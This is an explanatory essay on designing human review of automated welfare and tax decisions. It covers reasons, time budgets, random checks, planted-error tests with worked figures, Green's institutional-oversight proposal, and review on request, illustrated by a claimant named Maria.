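The Home Office tool asked officials for reasons only when they disagreed with it, which made agreeing the easy choice. Asking for reasons in both cases removes that incentive to agree, but officials can satisfy the requirement with a stock phrase such as "income above limit".

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, suggests a more demanding rule for people who supervise AI agents that write software. Every important choice, including an approval, should come with the condition that would have reversed it. In Maria's case, the caseworker might write: "Refused because March income was 2,550 euros. I would have granted the claim if part of this had been a one-off payment." Writing the second sentence is likely to make the caseworker consider whether the income included such a payment.

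A caseworker can invent such a condition, but a colleague can check it. Lumbroso proposes testing whether a second reader can use a record to predict what would happen if the facts changed slightly. A supervisor could give the caseworker a similar file with a one-off payment and see whether they grant it. Lumbroso illustrates the idea with a few software projects but offers no controlled evidence, so nobody knows whether it would improve benefits decisions.

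If each reason takes two minutes to write, a caseworker with 120 files a day will spend four hours writing reasons. An authority could reasonably require them only for refusals and other decisions that harm someone.

### A time budget for each case

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made estimates from tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's advice. On average they moved about halfway towards the AI's figure, whether this made their answer better or worse. The advice influenced them more when they were under time pressure.

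A daily target of 120 files treats all files alike, allowing an average of four minutes each in an eight-hour day. A time budget is instead based on how long a proper review takes. Suppose an office has 1,000 proposed refusals a month. It might allow 5 minutes each for 700 simple ones, 20 minutes each for 250 that need a telephone call, and 90 minutes each for 50 that involve disputed evidence. That comes to about 217 hours, compared with 67 at four minutes per file. An authority that can't pay for the extra 150 hours should say so before it tells a court or a parliament that officials review every refusal.

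Reviewers should be free to use the budgeted time but not required to. A compulsory wait helped in the meal experiment, but participants there had only a photograph to think about. A caseworker who has to keep a file open for 20 minutes could spend that time answering emails.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

Officials have limited hours, so they can review each file better if the program sends them fewer. It could send only those where its confidence is low or the records conflict. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that alerts an official when income records do not match what the applicant declared. It also warns that many systems have no such mechanism, and that even a system that detects uncertainty may proceed anyway.

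This filter would have missed Maria's case. Her declaration matched the tax register exactly, so the program gave no sign of uncertainty even though its result was wrong. A rule that flagged unusual changes would have done better, since her income had jumped from 1,650 to 2,550 euros in one month.

Experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) suggest that software makes reviewers less likely to refer difficult files to a more experienced colleague. Participants who could decline to answer did so 35 percent of the time without AI advice, but only 1 percent of the time with it. The second figure rose to just 7 percent when correct answers earned money. An office that wants caseworkers to admit doubt should therefore ask whether they are unsure before showing them the recommendation, and should not count a referral as an unfinished file.

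People also help identify doubtful cases when they contest a result or, in Germany, fill in the free-text field on their tax return.

### Random full checks

Random full checks, which the German tax code already requires, can find some of the cases that the filters miss. An experienced official decides each selected claim afresh from the original evidence.

A simple random sample may include too few people from a small group to reveal a pattern of mistakes. Suppose 300 of 10,000 claimants have irregular pay and the program gets a third of their claims wrong. A 2 percent sample would include about six of these people and two of the mistakes. If the authority instead checks 100 of the 300, it should find about 33 mistakes. The EDPS similarly recommends samples that represent different groups, and more checks where the risk is high or the program's confidence is low.

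Officials usually make these checks after the decision has taken effect, so a claimant may already have missed a rent payment. The check corrects only that claimant's file. Its value to other claimants depends on whether the authority then searches for similar cases, reopens them and changes the program.

### What planted errors can measure

Airport security staff lose attention as they look at thousands of harmless bags. A technique called Threat Image Projection inserts fictional dangerous objects into their X-ray images at unpredictable moments, and they find out immediately whether they spotted each one. The EDPS recommends similar tests for people who oversee automated decisions. A benefits office could use invented claimants or old files whose correct outcome it has already established, as long as the software cannot send out real letters or payments for them.

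Suppose an authority slips 200 wrong refusals into the queue and its reviewers catch 60. The detection rate is 60 ÷ 200 = 30 percent. Another 200 files would give a slightly different figure, so the authority needs a margin of error. The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 200), or about 3.2 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95 percent interval of about 24 to 36 percent.

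The authority can conclude that its reviewers miss most mistakes of the kind it planted, and it can estimate how many real mistakes got through. If reviewers correctly reversed 90 real refusals in the same period, and these were 30 percent of all the wrong ones, there were about 300 wrong refusals, of which 210 were issued. The ends of the interval give a total of between about 250 and 380 wrong refusals.

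This estimate assumes that the planted mistakes are as hard to spot as the real ones. If all 200 files contain a wrong birth date or a misplaced decimal point, the test does not show whether reviewers would notice a problem like Maria's, where every number is correct. Past mistakes found through appeals and random checks make better tests than mistakes a manager invents.

The result is also weak evidence about individual reviewers. If ten people each get 20 planted files and one catches six, that person's true rate could be anywhere from roughly 10 to 50 percent. A manager should not discipline anyone on that basis. A reviewer who fears punishment for missed mistakes may also start rejecting correct results.

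A detection rate also does not show whether review does more good than harm. If the program is wrong 5 percent of the time, these reviewers do more good than harm only if they wrongly reverse fewer than about 1.6 percent of its correct results. Suppose the authority also plants 200 correct refusals and reviewers wrongly reverse two. The true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 3.6 percent, so the authority still would not know whether it is below 1.6 percent. The authority would need about 1,500 correct files to measure a rate of 1 percent to within half a percentage point.

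Planted errors are most useful for comparing arrangements. If reviewers catch 90 of 200 planted errors after the office starts hiding the recommendation, the improvement is almost certainly real, but if they catch 70, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Reviewing as a job

All these measures assume that reviewers will stay attentive for years. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked specialists in psychology and computer science to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to focus on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer the AI was likely to misjudge.

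In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week between statistics students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors found the work repetitive, had little contact with the students and could not tell whether their comments changed anything. The researchers then redesigned the software. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review made the work more interesting, and a way to share cases with colleagues made it less lonely. But the tutors still doubted that their comments mattered, with some reason, since the lecturer used the comments to update the assistant only once.

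The last finding probably applies to caseworkers too, although eight tutors are a small group and a mistake about statistics is less serious than a wrongful refusal. Someone who corrects the same back-pay mistake every week and never sees the program change will eventually wonder why they bother. The authority should tell reviewers what happened to the mistakes they reported, which requires making someone responsible for fixing them.

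Reviewers also respond to what their employer wants. The EDPS describes a 2025 study by the European Commission's research service in which 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending followed discriminatory recommendations as readily as fair ones and tended to put the company's interests before fairness. If an authority mainly wants to save money, as the High Court found in South Africa, hiding the recommendation from its staff will do little.

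### Green's case for approving the system instead

Green thinks lawmakers rely on reviewers far too much. He examined 41 documents from around the world that call for human oversight of government algorithms. They include 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance and ten documents about American risk scores in criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty of the 41 restrict decisions made solely by automated systems, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

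He finds two flaws in these policies. One is that they assume people can oversee the program effectively, when most of the evidence suggests otherwise. An authority can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a token reviewer. Officials with discretion often override the program in the wrong cases. Policies that demand meaningful involvement require reviewers to understand the program, weigh all the relevant information and be free to disagree. But reviewers who are free to disagree don't necessarily do so wisely, explanations can increase trust in wrong answers, and automation bias persists even after training.

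The other flaw is that a promise of human oversight makes a bad system look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the score is pointless if it is not allowed to change any sentence, and that it needs to be good enough for that purpose if it does. Because the court relied on judges' discretion, it could avoid deciding whether COMPAS was good enough to influence sentences.

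Oversight also shifts blame onto the people who use a system. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the software and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies responsible because they chose to deploy such a system.

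He therefore proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency has to make its case before it uses an algorithm. Some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, he would ban outright. For the rest, the agency must consider how much discretion the decision needs and how far independent testing shows that the algorithm can be trusted:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
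|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is trustworthy | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit |
| Algorithm is not trustworthy | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit | Only people decide |

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together must show that they do so successfully. It would test the combination first with members of the public, then with the officials who will use it, and keep monitoring it after launch. The agency would publish all this in a report, and could not use the algorithm until the public or an elected body had approved it. For cities, Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology. Federal agencies could publish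 a proposal and answer public comments, as they already do for new regulations.

Green's first criticism now looks too sweeping, given how well the judge in the Wisconsin bail trial and Allegheny County's hotline workers did. But this does not weaken his proposal much, because an agency with good reviewers could prove that they are good. The proposal might well have stopped Robodebt. If the Australian government had been required to publish its averaging method and ask for comments, welfare lawyers would have pointed out the flaw within days.

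A more serious objection is that approving a system does not help a person whose case is unusual. Imagine that the housing allowance program gets 98 percent of claims right in tests, that caseworkers get only 95 percent right, and that an elected council approves the program after careful debate. Maria's claim needs little discretion, so Green's table would leave it mainly or entirely to the program. Her claim would still be among the 2 percent the program gets wrong, and the council's approval would not help her pay her rent. She needs someone who can hear about the overtime and change the result.

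Green does not want to abolish human review, but he has little faith in review on request either. He writes that it burdens people who have already suffered harm, that many lack the knowledge or means to use it, and that reviewers are poor judges of algorithms. The last objection is weaker when someone like Maria asks for the review, because she brings the missing fact and a payslip to prove it, so the official does not have to guess where the program went wrong. The EDPS describes a related proposal by Laux, which also requires agencies to justify their systems but adds that people must be able to challenge decisions in court. An agency needs an approval process to stop a bad formula before it harms thousands of people, and it also needs individual review because even a good formula can miss relevant facts.

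### Review of every case or review on request

An authority with limited hours for review can spend a few minutes on every refusal or much longer on those that people contest. Suppose a program refuses 3,000 claims, 400 of them wrongly. Officials catch 30 percent of the mistakes if they review each file for four minutes, and 90 percent if they take 33 minutes and telephone the claimant. Suppose also that 260 of the people rightly refused ask for a review.

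| Arrangement | Files reviewed | Staff hours | Wrong refusals corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick review of every refusal | 3,000 | 200 | 120 |
| Thorough review on request, if a quarter of the wrongly refused ask | 360 | About 200 | 90 |
| Thorough review on request, if half of them ask | 460 | About 250 | 180 |

With these invented figures, review on request corrects more mistakes if more than a third of wrongly refused people ask for it. An authority should therefore estimate that share, which it can do by fully checking a random sample of uncontested refusals.

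The people who do not ask for a review may be the ones who most need help. In both Michigan's fraud system and Robodebt, not replying counted against people. Someone who is ill, has moved house or does not read the official language well can easily miss a deadline. Others assume that the computer must be right. Hardly anyone complains when an application is wrongly approved. As South Africa's grant tribunal shows, a large number of appeals does not prove that the right to ask for a review works.

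Quick review of every case reaches people who stay silent, but it works poorly when the file lacks the decisive fact. Four more minutes with Maria's tax record would not have revealed her overtime. For refusals, an authority can combine the advantages of both approaches by contacting people before it decides, reviewing the case thoroughly if they reply, and having an official try to reach vulnerable people another way if they do not. It can keep quick checks for decisions that would do little harm if wrong.

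Review on request also depends on the notice. "Your income exceeds the limit" tells Maria very little, and a list of her legal rights would not tell her that the overtime matters. A usable notice could read:

> A computer program refused your claim because your income in March was 2,550 euros and the limit is 1,800 euros. It counted everything you received that month as regular income. If part of it was a one-off payment, such as overdue wages, please tell us by 30 June. You can call, write or visit us, and send new documents. An official who can change the decision will look at your claim again.

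The second sentence is the most important because it reveals the assumption the program made. Writing it also tests whether the authority knows what its program assumes. The notice should also state what happens to any existing payments during the review. If they stop immediately, a tenant who wins after three months may already have lost the flat.
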